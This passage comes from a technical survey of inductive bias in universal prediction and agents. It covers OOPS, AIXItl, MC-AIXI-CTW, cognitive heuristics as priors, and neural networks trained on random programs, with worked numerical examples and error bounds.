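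With a language of about 70 instructions, OOPS could not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer of the time. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, each of which was to write a row of 1s followed by equally many 2s. It found a general program for these in about 0.3 days. About three days into the run, it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and within four days it had completed all 60 tasks, up to 30 disks. The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, several of which the recursion for the disks also needs. The Hanoi program does not call the earlier one.

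The table converts Schmidhuber's probabilities for the Hanoi program into bits.

| Conditions of the search | Probability | Equivalent length |
|---|---|---|
| without the easier tasks | $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ | 44 bits |
| after the easier tasks | $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$ | 33 bits |
| with only the seven instructions it needs | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 bits |

Schmidhuber estimated that the easier tasks sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, from several years to a few days. The last row gives a result he calculated but did not test. He estimated that discarding all the other instructions would allow a solution for ten disks in under an hour with no training, but the language would no longer be universal.

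Schmidhuber helped OOPS solve the puzzle by supplying instructions for moving a disk and exchanging pegs, raising the probabilities of useful instructions, and choosing the easier tasks that came before it. He acknowledges that these choices contain substantial prior knowledge, and that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than trying the final task directly. OOPS also has to undo the effects of each failed program before trying the next. It can do this in a simulation, but a physical robot may be unable to return to its earlier state, and an agent cannot leave a trap once it has entered one.

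### The running time of AIXItl

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, limits policies to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, it first searches all proofs up to some length $l_P$ for those showing that a policy never overestimates its own value, which takes time of order $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$. In each cycle it then runs every policy that has such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate of its own value, which takes time of order $2^l \times t$.

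With a length limit of $l = 30$ bits and a time limit of $t = 1{,}000$ steps, AIXItl takes about $10^{12}$ steps for each action, ignoring the constant factor. If a change of reference machine makes a good 30-bit policy ten bits longer, AIXItl needs a limit of 40 bits to include it, and every action takes 1,024 times as long.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains why the construction allows such a slowdown. Ideally, an agent that uses $t$ steps per cycle would be at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit. Such an agent may not exist, just as no predictor with a time limit dominates all others with the same limit.

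In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012), Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues consider this inefficiency an obvious drawback and hope to reduce it by adding cognitive functions as search heuristics. They also imagine two AIXItl agents playing rock-paper-scissors many times. They expect the agent with more computing power to win, although its opponent could draw on average by choosing at random.

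### Randomness for an observer with limited time

A limit on computing time can make an orderly source look random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that assign probabilities to data $X$ within a time limit $T$. Among these they choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \big\{\,\text{length}(P) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}.$$

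The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The expected loss of $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to that observer.

A string can look random to an observer with limited computing time even if its Kolmogorov complexity is low. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random seed of 128 bits into a string of a million bits. The string has low complexity because a program needs only the generator and the seed to produce it, and the Solomonoff prior would learn to predict it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly as much entropy as real coin tosses and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has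 proved.

The speed prior would also learn the million bits, since the program with the correct seed runs quickly. But Levin search would have to try on the order of $2^{128}$ seeds to find the correct one, so a penalty on running time doesn't measure how hard a program is to find.

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on three cellular automata. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 applications of the automaton's rule. Each rule takes eight bits to specify, so the programs for all three are about equally short. The models quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computing time.

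Finzi and colleagues attribute the failure on rule 30 to how hard it is to predict with limited computation. But 48 applications to 64 cells require only 3,072 cell updates, so a short program could predict every row exactly in a modest amount of time. In a separate test with eight applications, a model learned to predict rule 30 forwards. The failure therefore seems to depend at least as much on which programs training can find as on how long those programs take to run.

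Raising the time limit never increases the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues expect that an observer with more time will usually find more structure and less randomness, though they report an exception.

### Weights, search order and restriction

A designer can reweight hypotheses, change the order in which the learner tries them, or remove some of them. More computing time affects these choices differently.

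| Source of the bias | Example | Does more computing time undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| weights | speed prior, dogmatic prior | no |
| search order | raised instruction probabilities in OOPS | yes, if the learner goes on to compare all candidates |
| restriction | a language with only seven instructions | no, unless the designer also lifts the restriction |

AIXI has unlimited computing time by definition, but under the dogmatic prior it never pulls the better lever. Similarly, a faster computer calculates the speed prior more accurately, but the prior still penalizes slow programs.

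Search order matters less over time if the learner keeps adding up the weights of the programs it finds. The running total for the Solomonoff prior approaches the same value in any order, provided that every program eventually gets enough time. But if the search stops at its first success, the bias from its order remains. In the earlier example, such a search returned the 9-bit program, and a faster computer would only return it sooner.

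Restrictions can be harder to notice because they often make a learner practical. Filan and colleagues discuss a predictor by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time, but whose designer must fix in advance how long its hypotheses may run. Its class excludes sources that need more time, no matter how much data it receives. In AIXItl, raising the length limit $l$ and the time limit $t$ admits policies that were too long or too slow, but not those for which no proof exists.

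Giving a working system more time on the same data can partly distinguish these cases. If a preference fades, it came from the search order or from a restriction that loosens with more time. If it persists, data that contradict it can help to separate the remaining explanations, because such data can raise the weight of a hypothesis that started with a small one but can't restore a hypothesis that the designer removed.

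## Memory, attention and planning as forms of bias

People need far less computing time than Levin search would, and psychologists attribute this partly to memory, attention, perception and planning. Potapov and colleagues argue that these functions supply priors and search heuristics that make a universal agent efficient in our world, but do not let a mind do anything that such an agent could not do in principle. They call these priors and heuristics a "cognitive bias", although psychologists use the phrase for errors of judgement.

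In 2012, most researchers who hoped to build a general intelligence were working on cognitive architectures, programs that combine separate modules for functions such as vision and reasoning. Each module can learn only some of the patterns that a program can produce. Potapov and colleagues claim that no combination of such modules will be universal. This claim is too strong in general, because a computer is a combination of simple parts, none of which is universal. It is more plausible for modules that discard whatever they can't represent before passing information on.

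Universal agents, by contrast, need impossible amounts of computation. Potapov and colleagues imagine an agent with as little bias as possible that improves its own program as it gains experience. Even if it wasted no computation, it would need too many actions in the real world to gather the information it lacked, and might have to repeat the whole of evolution. They therefore want to add human cognitive functions to the agent one at a time while keeping it universal.

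Their paper outlines a research programme, without theorems or experiments, and leaves the mathematics of representations to later papers. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) addresses that topic. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013), which cites the 2012 paper, concerns combinators, the basic functions of combinatory logic. Adding a combinator shortens the programs that use it, which changes the weights of hypotheses, as changing the reference machine does.

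### Perception

An unbounded agent considers programs that reproduce its entire sensory history, and it has no separate faculty of perception. A program for a single picture may be more than a million bits long. There are more than $10^{301{,}000}$ strings of a million bits, so no search could try them all.

Potapov and colleagues propose dividing the history into fragments and modelling each one separately. Division alone makes the total description much longer, because each fragment's model has to repeat what the fragments have in common. The learner should therefore extract this common part, which they call a representation, once and use it as background information when searching for each fragment's model.

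Suppose ten pictures share 20 bits of structure and each has 10 bits of its own. The table ignores running time and counts all programs of the required length.

| Method | Total description | Programs to try |
|---|---|---|
| one program for all ten pictures | 120 bits | $2^{120}$, about $10^{36}$ |
| ten separate programs | 300 bits | $10 \times 2^{30}$, about 10 billion |
| ten separate programs with a known representation | 120 bits | $10 \times 2^{10}$, about 10,000 |

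A learner that doesn't know the representation could repeat the ten short searches for each of the $2^{20}$ candidates. That again comes to about 10 billion programs, but afterwards each new picture of the same kind takes only about 1,000.

The representation changes the weights of hypotheses, since a picture that fits it takes 20 fewer bits to describe. Dividing the history into parts with separate models removes hypotheses. If the tenth picture is an exact copy of the first, a program for the whole history can encode the repetition briefly, but a separate model for the tenth picture has to describe it again. Potapov and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the task too finely makes the models worse, and they suggest feedback between levels of description. They also consider it unavoidable to keep only a few models instead of summing over infinitely many. To reduce the resulting loss, they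 suggest including some "uncertain models" that contain simplified information about the alternatives.

### Memory

AIXI keeps its raw history and compares every program with all of it at each step. Potapov and colleagues consider it wasteful to rebuild models each time, and propose that the agent store models, then retrieve and adjust them when needed. They suggest that semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, corresponds to stored representations. Episodic memory, which holds particular events, would correspond to models of specific data expressed in those representations.

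Storing a model changes the search order, because the learner tries variations on it before anything else. OOPS did this when it extended its latest successful program. With more time, the learner can still try other hypotheses if it has kept the data needed to test them.

A learner that discards old data rules out hypotheses that depend on those data. Suppose it can base each forecast only on the last two bits, and the data repeat 0001. After 00, the next bit is equally often 0 or 1, so the learner has a log loss of one bit on each of two forecasts in every block of four, however long the pattern continues. With three bits of memory, it would learn to predict the whole sequence.

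### Attention

Potapov and colleagues trace attention to the management of limited resources. An agent with unlimited computing time would not need to divide it. In visual attention, for instance, an agent devotes more analysis to the part of a scene that is most informative or most relevant to its goals. They also count the division of time among hypotheses as attention, which makes Levin search an elementary case, since it gives shorter programs more time.

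Attention changes only the search order if every part of the scene gets some time. An agent that spends 99 per cent of its time on moving objects and 1 per cent on everything else will take up to 100 times longer to find a pattern in the background than if it spent all its time there. But if the agent spends no time on the background, attention removes every hypothesis about the background.

Eye movements also affect which data an agent receives. An agent that always looks left gets no data about what happens on the right, just as an agent that only ever pulls one lever of a bandit gets no data about the others. Extra computing time will not help either agent.

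### Planning

AIXI already looks ahead by considering every possible sequence of actions and percepts. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are $4^{10}$ (about a million) sequences of ten steps and about $10^{12}$ of twenty. Potapov and colleagues call this brute force and use the term "planning" for two shortcuts.

An agent can reduce the search that planning requires in two ways. It can reuse earlier search by keeping the part of its plan that fits what happened after each action and adjusting it, instead of starting again. It can also plan in generalised actions, which become more abstract the further ahead it looks. If each generalised action, such as "walk to the door", stands for five moves, a plan of twenty moves has only four parts.

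Reusing a plan changes how quickly the agent finds a good action, without ruling any out. If the agent considers only generalised actions, however, it loses some plans. For example, it could not decide to stop after three of the five moves. Potapov and colleagues concede that generalised actions don't fit directly into the framework of universal induction, and that no theory explains how an agent could invent arbitrary search heuristics. They also mention that human chess players nearly always relied on plans, while chess programs did without plans of that kind. Since those programs beat the best human players, fast computation can apparently replace such plans, at least in chess.

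| Function | Weights | Search order | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| perception | a representation shortens some descriptions | the learner models one fragment at a time | links between fragments that the representation omits |
| memory | only through stored representations | the learner tries stored models first | hypotheses that depend on discarded data |
| attention | no change | some hypotheses get more time | hypotheses that get no time |
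| planning | no change | the agent starts from earlier plans | plans that the generalised actions cannot express |

Potapov and colleagues also discuss theory of mind, the ability to model other agents. They want it to shift the prior without restricting the hypotheses, so it belongs under weights. Motivation fits none of the three columns. They describe pain, pleasure and curiosity as heuristics for survival, which an agent needs because it has never been dead and so cannot learn to predict death from experience. But an agent that maximises pleasure has a different goal from one that tries to survive, even if both have the same prior and search in the same order.

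### Keeping a share for the universal prior

Potapov and colleagues require that added structure leave the agent universal, but they don't say how to guarantee it. For prediction, a simple mixture is enough. Let $S$ be a structured prior, which may exclude many hypotheses, let $M$ be the Solomonoff prior, and define

$$P(x) = (1-d)\,S(x) + d\,M(x), \qquad d = 2^{-10}.$$

Since $P$ is at least as large as each of its two terms,

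$$\log_2\frac{M(x)}{P(x)} \le \log_2\frac1d = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{S(x)}{P(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{1-d} \approx 0.0014.$$

The mixture $P$ never loses more than 10 bits relative to the universal prior $M$, or more than about 0.0014 bits relative to the structured prior $S$. If a program can approximate $S$ from below, $P$ is also a universal mixture, because it contains every hypothesis in $M$ with at least 1/1,024 of its weight in $M$. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that one can combine any two mixtures of environments this way.

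Suppose $S$ is the learner with a two-bit memory, already set to the correct frequency of each bit after each pair, and the data repeat 0001. $S$ loses two bits per block. If a 5-bit program prints the sequence, $M$ loses at most five bits in total. After eight blocks, $S$ has given the data a probability of $2^{-16}$, while the universal term in the mixture is at least $2^{-15}$, so most of the weight is on the universal part from then on. The mixture's total loss never exceeds 15 bits, whereas $S$ alone loses 2,000 bits over 1,000 blocks.

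A designer can reserve computing time in a similar way, but the penalty is much larger. A universal search given 1/1,024 of the time takes 1,024 times longer than it would with all of it, while the structured search slows down by only about 0.1 per cent. A real learner would also have to replace $M$ with a time-limited search, and the 10-bit guarantee would then cover only hypotheses that the search could reach.

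For an agent that acts, a weight of 1/1,024 may be too small to matter. Suppose the structured part assumes that levers nobody has pulled pay nothing, which would be sensible in a place where most levers are disconnected. The agent gets 0.2 per pull from the left lever, and its discount factor is 0.9. If both parts predict these rewards equally well, the universal part keeps a share of about 1/1,024. According to the structured part, one pull of the right lever followed by a return to the left has a value of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. Even if the universal part is certain that the right lever pays 1 every time, the agent's estimate is at most

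$$\frac{1023 \times 0.18 + 1}{1024} \approx 0.181.$$

This is below 0.2, so the agent never tries the right lever. Unlike the dogmatic prior, the structured prior does not predict punishment for trying it. With a discount factor above about 0.996, the possible gain would outweigh the reward lost on a wasted pull, so a sufficiently patient agent could still try the lever under the structured prior, though not under the dogmatic one.

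Veness and colleagues give separate theorems for prediction and action. Their bound on prediction error holds for every sequence of actions, so an agent forced to pull both levers would soon predict both correctly. But we cannot infer from the bound whether the agent will choose to pull both. They also prove that a Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the best possible, but they assume that the environment has fixed rules and a limited memory, and that some policy keeps returning to every possible situation.

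### Memory and weights in MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. One can examine this agent's memory, prior weights and planning separately.

CTW stands for context tree weighting, an algorithm that predicts each bit from the bits just before it. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. To predict the next bit with a tree, one starts at the root and follows the branch for the latest bit, then the branch for the bit before that, and so on until reaching a leaf. The leaf holds a probability for the next bit.

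The pattern 0001 needs a tree with four leaves. If the latest bit is a 1, the next is a 0. If the last two bits are 10, the next is also a 0. If the last two bits are 00, the prediction depends on the bit before them, and is a 0 after 100 and a 1 after 000.

The agent's memory is the maximum depth of the trees, $D$. Each tree's weight comes from a code for its shape, with a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf, except that leaves at depth $D$ need no symbol because the tree can't branch there. A tree with a code of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the weights of all the trees add up to one. For $D = 3$, the tree above has the code 10101 and a weight of 1/32, while a tree that ignores the past has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. The code therefore gives less weight to trees with more branches, and the limit $D$ excludes deeper trees entirely, such as the tree for 0001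 when $D = 2$.

There are 26 trees of depth three or less, 677 of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less, so an agent could not go through them one by one at the depths it needs. Context tree weighting computes their exact weighted sum with work proportional to $D$ for each bit. Each node $n$ above the maximum depth combines two probabilities for the bits that have followed its context:

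$$P_n = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{stop}}(n) + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

The first term treats the node as a leaf, and the second uses the results of its two branches. After $a$ 0s and $b$ 1s, a leaf assigns a probability of $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ to the next bit being 1. After ten 0s and no 1s, this is about 4.5 per cent.

### Planning in MC-AIXI-CTW

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures using its own forecasts, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

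$$\text{average reward so far} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}},$$

where $T$ counts the earlier visits to that point and $T_a$ counts how often the agent chose $a$ there. The average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $C$ sets how strongly the agent favours neglected actions. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 from 90 trials and another has 0.5 from 10. With $C = 1$, their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the agent tries the second. Beyond the part of the tree it has built, it acts at random until it reaches a fixed horizon.

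With enough simulations, the estimates from Monte Carlo tree search approach those of a complete search up to the horizon, and the random actions no longer affect them. The method therefore changes the search order, an effect that more computing time removes. But the horizon is a restriction, because rewards beyond it don't count. The agent can also miss the benefit of gathering information if that benefit would come after the horizon, so Veness and colleagues had to make the agent explore at random.

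They tested the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time, while opening the wrong door gives −100. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before opening a door. After a learning phase, they measured the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles. They then replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that simulates each possible next action many times, followed by random actions, and chooses the action with the best average reward. Both planners ran the same total number of simulations per decision.

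| Problem | Memory in bits | Horizon in steps | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-dimensional maze | 32 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| noughts and crosses | 64 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
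| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These results were near the best possible. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, the best possible average against the opponent used is 1/18, or about 0.056. Reaching it took five million cycles of experience. Each decision in Tiger took about 11 seconds on a workstation of the time.

The agent matched or outperformed two earlier algorithms on all eight problems. One of them, U-Tree, divides its history into states whenever a statistical test suggests that a distinction matters for reward. Veness and colleagues warn that U-Tree may settle too early on a poor set of states and never recover. Context tree weighting avoids this error because it sums over every tree up to depth $D$.

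They also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. One reason may be that its memory held only 96 bits, which is fewer than four cycles at 26 bits each.

### Whether limited memory is a preference

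One can object that an agent like this has a short memory rather than a preference for short memories. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same approach, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". However, Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent will perform poorly wherever a suffix tree of limited depth predicts poorly, and that it could not realistically cope with real images or sound.

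A 1998 extension of context tree weighting removes the depth limit. Deep trees then have small weights rather than zero, so the memory limit becomes a preference for shorter memory. In the worst case, however, the time per forecast grows with the length of the history.

The format of the hypotheses would still matter. Suppose a button switches a hidden lamp on or off, and an agent can check the lamp only once every 20 cycles. An ordinary program needs to store only one bit, for whether the lamp is on. A suffix tree needs a separate leaf for each possible series of presses since the last check, which means at least $2^{20}$ leaves, or about a million. Its weight would be negligible, and the agent would need separate experience of each series.

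Veness and colleagues suggest letting the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, which lets a designer give the agent expert knowledge. If one question is whether the number of presses since the last check is odd, a very small tree can predict the lamp. If the designer combines the new trees with the old ones in a mixture, this knowledge changes the hypotheses' weights without removing any of them.

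### Whether planning belongs to the prior

Planning is less clearly an inductive bias, because a planner need not affect which continuation of the data the learner predicts. In Extended Tiger, two planners used the same learned model, but one earned about 4 per cycle and the other about −1, roughly what an agent would earn by only listening. The difference came from the rules they used to turn forecasts into actions. Planning can still affect later forecasts, since the agent's actions determine what data it receives.

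Newer agents make this division less clear. Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, a computable version of their agent AIQI. It uses context trees to forecast the total reward that follows each action, without simulating the future. In a comparison on three of the problems in the table, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles to keep the running time manageable, but ran AIQI-CTW for 100,000. In AIQI, a prior over predictors of reward partly replaces the planning used in AIXI, so a preference for an action can come from the weights.

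But the prior does not completely replace planning. Kim and Lee prove this with a task divided into episodes. Choosing action 1 at every step of an episode earns a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with action 1 but later choosing another action earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of another agent that often starts with action 1 but completes the sequence only one time in ten. AIQI correctly learns that starting with action 1 earned 0.1 on average, so it prefers a different first action, which earns 0.2. An agent with a model of the task could work out that it would complete the sequence itself and earn 1.

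Veness and colleagues also tried using learning to improve planning. They trained a context tree model to predict which actions the tree search would choose, and used its predictions in place of random actions in the simulations. This improved the agent's results in the cheese maze, and they report similar behaviour on the other problems they tested. The learned predictions changed the search order, and Potapov and colleagues suggest that remembered plans should do much the same.

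### Built-in and learned structure

A different objection is that designers should not build in such structure at all. Ebtekar and colleagues quote a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". In computer vision, one of his examples, neural networks that assumed little more than that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image greatly outperformed earlier systems based on hand-designed features. Ebtekar and colleagues add that designs with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks.

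Potapov and colleagues partly agree. They say it is always easy to find kinds of images that a vision system with a restricted representation can't learn, and they would eventually like the agent to construct its own representations. But they expect an agent with no initial structure to take far too long.

Sutton's example is stronger evidence against removing hypotheses than against changing their weights. If a hand-designed feature discards part of an image, no later stage can recover it, however much data the system receives. If a designer instead mixes a structured prior with a universal one, a wrong structure adds at most 10 bits to the total log loss. Computing time is still a problem, because a learner that spends nearly all its time on the wrong structure may take 1,024 times longer to find the right one.

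## The priors that trained neural networks acquire

The neural networks that replaced hand-designed vision systems have less built-in structure, but they still favor some continuations of the data over others that fit equally well. This preference is implicit and comes from the architecture, which limits the functions a network can compute; the training procedure, which searches among those functions; and the training data, which determine how well each function scores. Together, these take the place of a universal agent's reference machine.

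### Training data as a prior

Engineers train a language model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its log loss on a large collection of sequences. Suppose each sequence comes from a source $\nu$ that was picked at random with probability $w_\nu$. The sequences then have the probabilities of the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, and the average loss of a predictor $\rho$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(x)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\Big].$$

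The last term is the expected regret of $\rho$ relative to $\xi$, which is zero if $\rho$ equals $\xi$ and positive otherwise. The predictor with the lowest loss is therefore the Bayesian mixture, with the sampling frequencies as its prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of their earlier work, uses this result to explain how a language model can adapt to a new text while its parameters stay fixed. A network that has learned the mixture changes its forecasts as it reads, as a Bayesian would.

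For example, suppose the training set contains only the outputs of the three programs from the first section. If they occur in the ratio 64 : 16 : 1, a perfectly trained network gives a fourth 0 a probability of 79 per cent after the input 000. If they occur equally often, the probability is 33 per cent. Adding more copies of a sequence to the training data has the same effect as shortening its program.

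A prompt, the text a user supplies before the network continues, works like background knowledge supplied before the data. If a network has trained on coins of every possible bias, a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails makes it forecast heads with about 70 per cent probability. According to Genewein and colleagues, a prompt can single out any source that has positive weight in the training data, but no source that has zero weight. Usually, no prompt can make the network keep weight divided among several sources in chosen proportions.

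How well a network predicts kinds of data missing from its training set is an empirical question. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image or audio data, and on combinations of these. They found that even small networks could predict several kinds of data well, but that these networks generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen. Large language models transferred better.

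Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch argument still applies after training, even if the training data come from a Solomonoff prior. Many functions fit all the training sequences but differ on other sequences, so the architecture and the training procedure must determine which one the network learns.

### Networks trained on random programs

No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, but it is easy in principle to sample from it by feeding random bits to the reference machine and recording the output. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) explains why such samples might be useful. If a predictor has learned the mixture over a class of machines, the usual regret bound applies to real data from any machine in that class, even though the predictor has never seen such data.

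Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks on the output of a universal machine, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Their machine, BrainPhoque, is a variant of BF, the language used in Legg and Veness's intelligence test. Its seven instructions move a pointer along a tape, change the value in the current cell, append that value to the output, or jump. The jump instructions are brackets, and the machine skips unmatched ones, so every string of instructions is a valid program. The output alphabet has 17 symbols.

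Since some random programs never stop, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. The networks were therefore learning a computable prior, and by Putnam's argument such a prior fails on some computable sequences. The limits also leave a program that prints all 256 symbols with fewer than four steps per symbol on average, enough for a short loop but not a long calculation.

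They also changed the probabilities of the programs, which increased the yield of programs they call interesting by a factor of 137, equivalent to about seven bits of program length. They prove that such a change is equivalent to choosing a different universal machine, as Sterkenburg had already shown. The designers' view of what is interesting therefore became part of the prior.

Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. An alphabet of 17 symbols allows 410 million different seven-symbol openings, so each network saw fewer than a sixth of them. Its predictions after an opening it had not seen depended on how it generalised.

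Nobody can calculate the ideal loss, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on it. They based the bound on the probability of the program that produced each sequence, after removing instructions that had no effect. All the networks did better than this bound without access to the program, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

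A network can beat the bound without being close to the Solomonoff prior, which adds up the weights of every program that prints a sequence. If eight programs of 20 bits print the same sequence, the prior's loss on it is at most 17 bits. A network with a loss of 19 bits would beat a 20-bit bound and still be at least two bits worse than the prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

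Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, to see whether they had learned anything useful for other data. Some of the networks trained on random programs did slightly better than random guessing. The researchers acknowledge that their machine does not necessarily give high probability to tasks that people care about, and suggest learning a better distribution over programs. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Cowsik and colleagues that does something similar by training the program generator along with the predictor.

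### What attention makes easier or harder to learn

A transformer is a neural network that represents each symbol of a sequence as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In an attention layer, the network scores each earlier position's relevance to the current one, then adds an average of the earlier positions' contents, weighted by these scores, to the current position's list.

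A recurrent network instead reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared transformers with four recurrent designs: a plain one, an LSTM (long short-term memory), which has a more elaborate memory, one with an external stack, and one with an external tape. They trained each design in three sizes, separately on random programs, the 15 algorithmic tasks, and sequences from random suffix trees, which MC-AIXI-CTW uses as hypotheses.

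Context tree weighting computes the best possible predictor for the suffix trees. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the large transformer matched it and the large LSTM came close. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst, although a tape should help a network remember more. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the networks never learned to use it. The large transformer was best by a clear margin on the algorithmic tasks. Its direct access to every earlier symbol probably helps with tasks such as reversing a string, which a recurrent network can do only if its memory holds the whole string.

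The ranking changed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. The transformers failed on both the suffix trees and the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs did best on the suffix trees. The training loss covered only the first 256 symbols, so it did not constrain later predictions. An LSTM applies the same update at every position, so a rule it learned at position 200 can still work at position 900. These transformers probably failed because they receive a numerical code for each position and had never seen the codes beyond 256 in training. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error over an infinite sequence, but it does not apply to a network that matches the right mixture for only the first 256 symbols.

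Among the networks trained on random programs, Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the suffix trees. The prior a network acquires therefore depends on its architecture even when the training data are the same.

Attention may also make long chains of dependent steps hard to learn. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the most direct design for imitating a program for $s$ steps would take $s$ layers, and their largest transformer had six. Transformers can sometimes use fewer layers. To imitate a machine with finitely many states, the number of layers needs to grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the base-two logarithm of 1,000 is about ten. A model can also perform more steps in sequence by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

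Finzi and colleagues trained models that learned eight applications of rule 30 but not 48. A limit on sequential steps could explain the difference. A prior based on program length would give the two tasks almost equal weight, since their programs differ only in the number of repetitions.

### Testing a network on a different machine

For an ideal learner, a different reference machine adds at most a constant to the total loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine how much of this guarantee remains if a network learns the mixture only approximately. They write $\eta$ for a limit on the network's excess training loss, the last term in the equation above. They measure error by the squared difference between forecast and true probability, added up over both possible bits and all steps. For a source with weight $w$ in the training mixture, the expected total error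 is at most about

$$1.1\,\Big(\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}\Big).$$

The ideal learner has only the first term. The second term contains the weight without a logarithm, which makes a large difference for rare sources. If $w = 2^{-20}$, then $\log_2(1/w)$ is 20 but $1/w$ is about a million.

Li and Teng prove that, in the worst case, the second term cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. A predictable sequence might have an opening with probability $2^{-20}$ under the training mixture. Replacing the network's next 1,000 forecasts on that sequence with probabilities of one half would add less than 0.001 bits to the average loss, because only about one training sequence in a million has this opening. But whenever that sequence does occur, the network would guess for 1,000 steps.

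Such errors are hard to see in an average. Li and Teng show that the average extra error is at most $0.69\,\eta$ if the test draws sources with the same frequencies as the training data. They suggest this helps explain why language models can score well on broad benchmarks and still do badly on rare tasks.

A change of reference machine changes the frequencies. Suppose the training data come from a universal prior on machine $U$, the test data come from one on machine $V$, and no source's complexity differs by more than $c$ bits between the two. The term $2^{-K(\nu)}$ for a source can then be up to $2^c$ times larger on $V$. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to one can add another factor of up to $2^c$, so a source may be up to $4^c$ times more common in the test than in training. Li and Teng prove that the average extra error, compared with the ideal predictor for the test, is at most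 a constant times

$$c + 4^c\,\eta.$$

If the network is perfect, $\eta$ is zero and only the first term remains, as in the earlier theory. Otherwise, $\eta$ is multiplied by $4^c$, where $c$ is the compiler constant. For $c = 10$, this factor is 1,048,576. The table uses the more exact form of the bound, $0.69\,\big(\sqrt{2c} + \sqrt{4^c\,\eta}\big)^2$, with $c = 10$.

| Excess training loss $\eta$, in bits per sequence | Limit on the average extra error |
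|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.000001 | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 7,900 |

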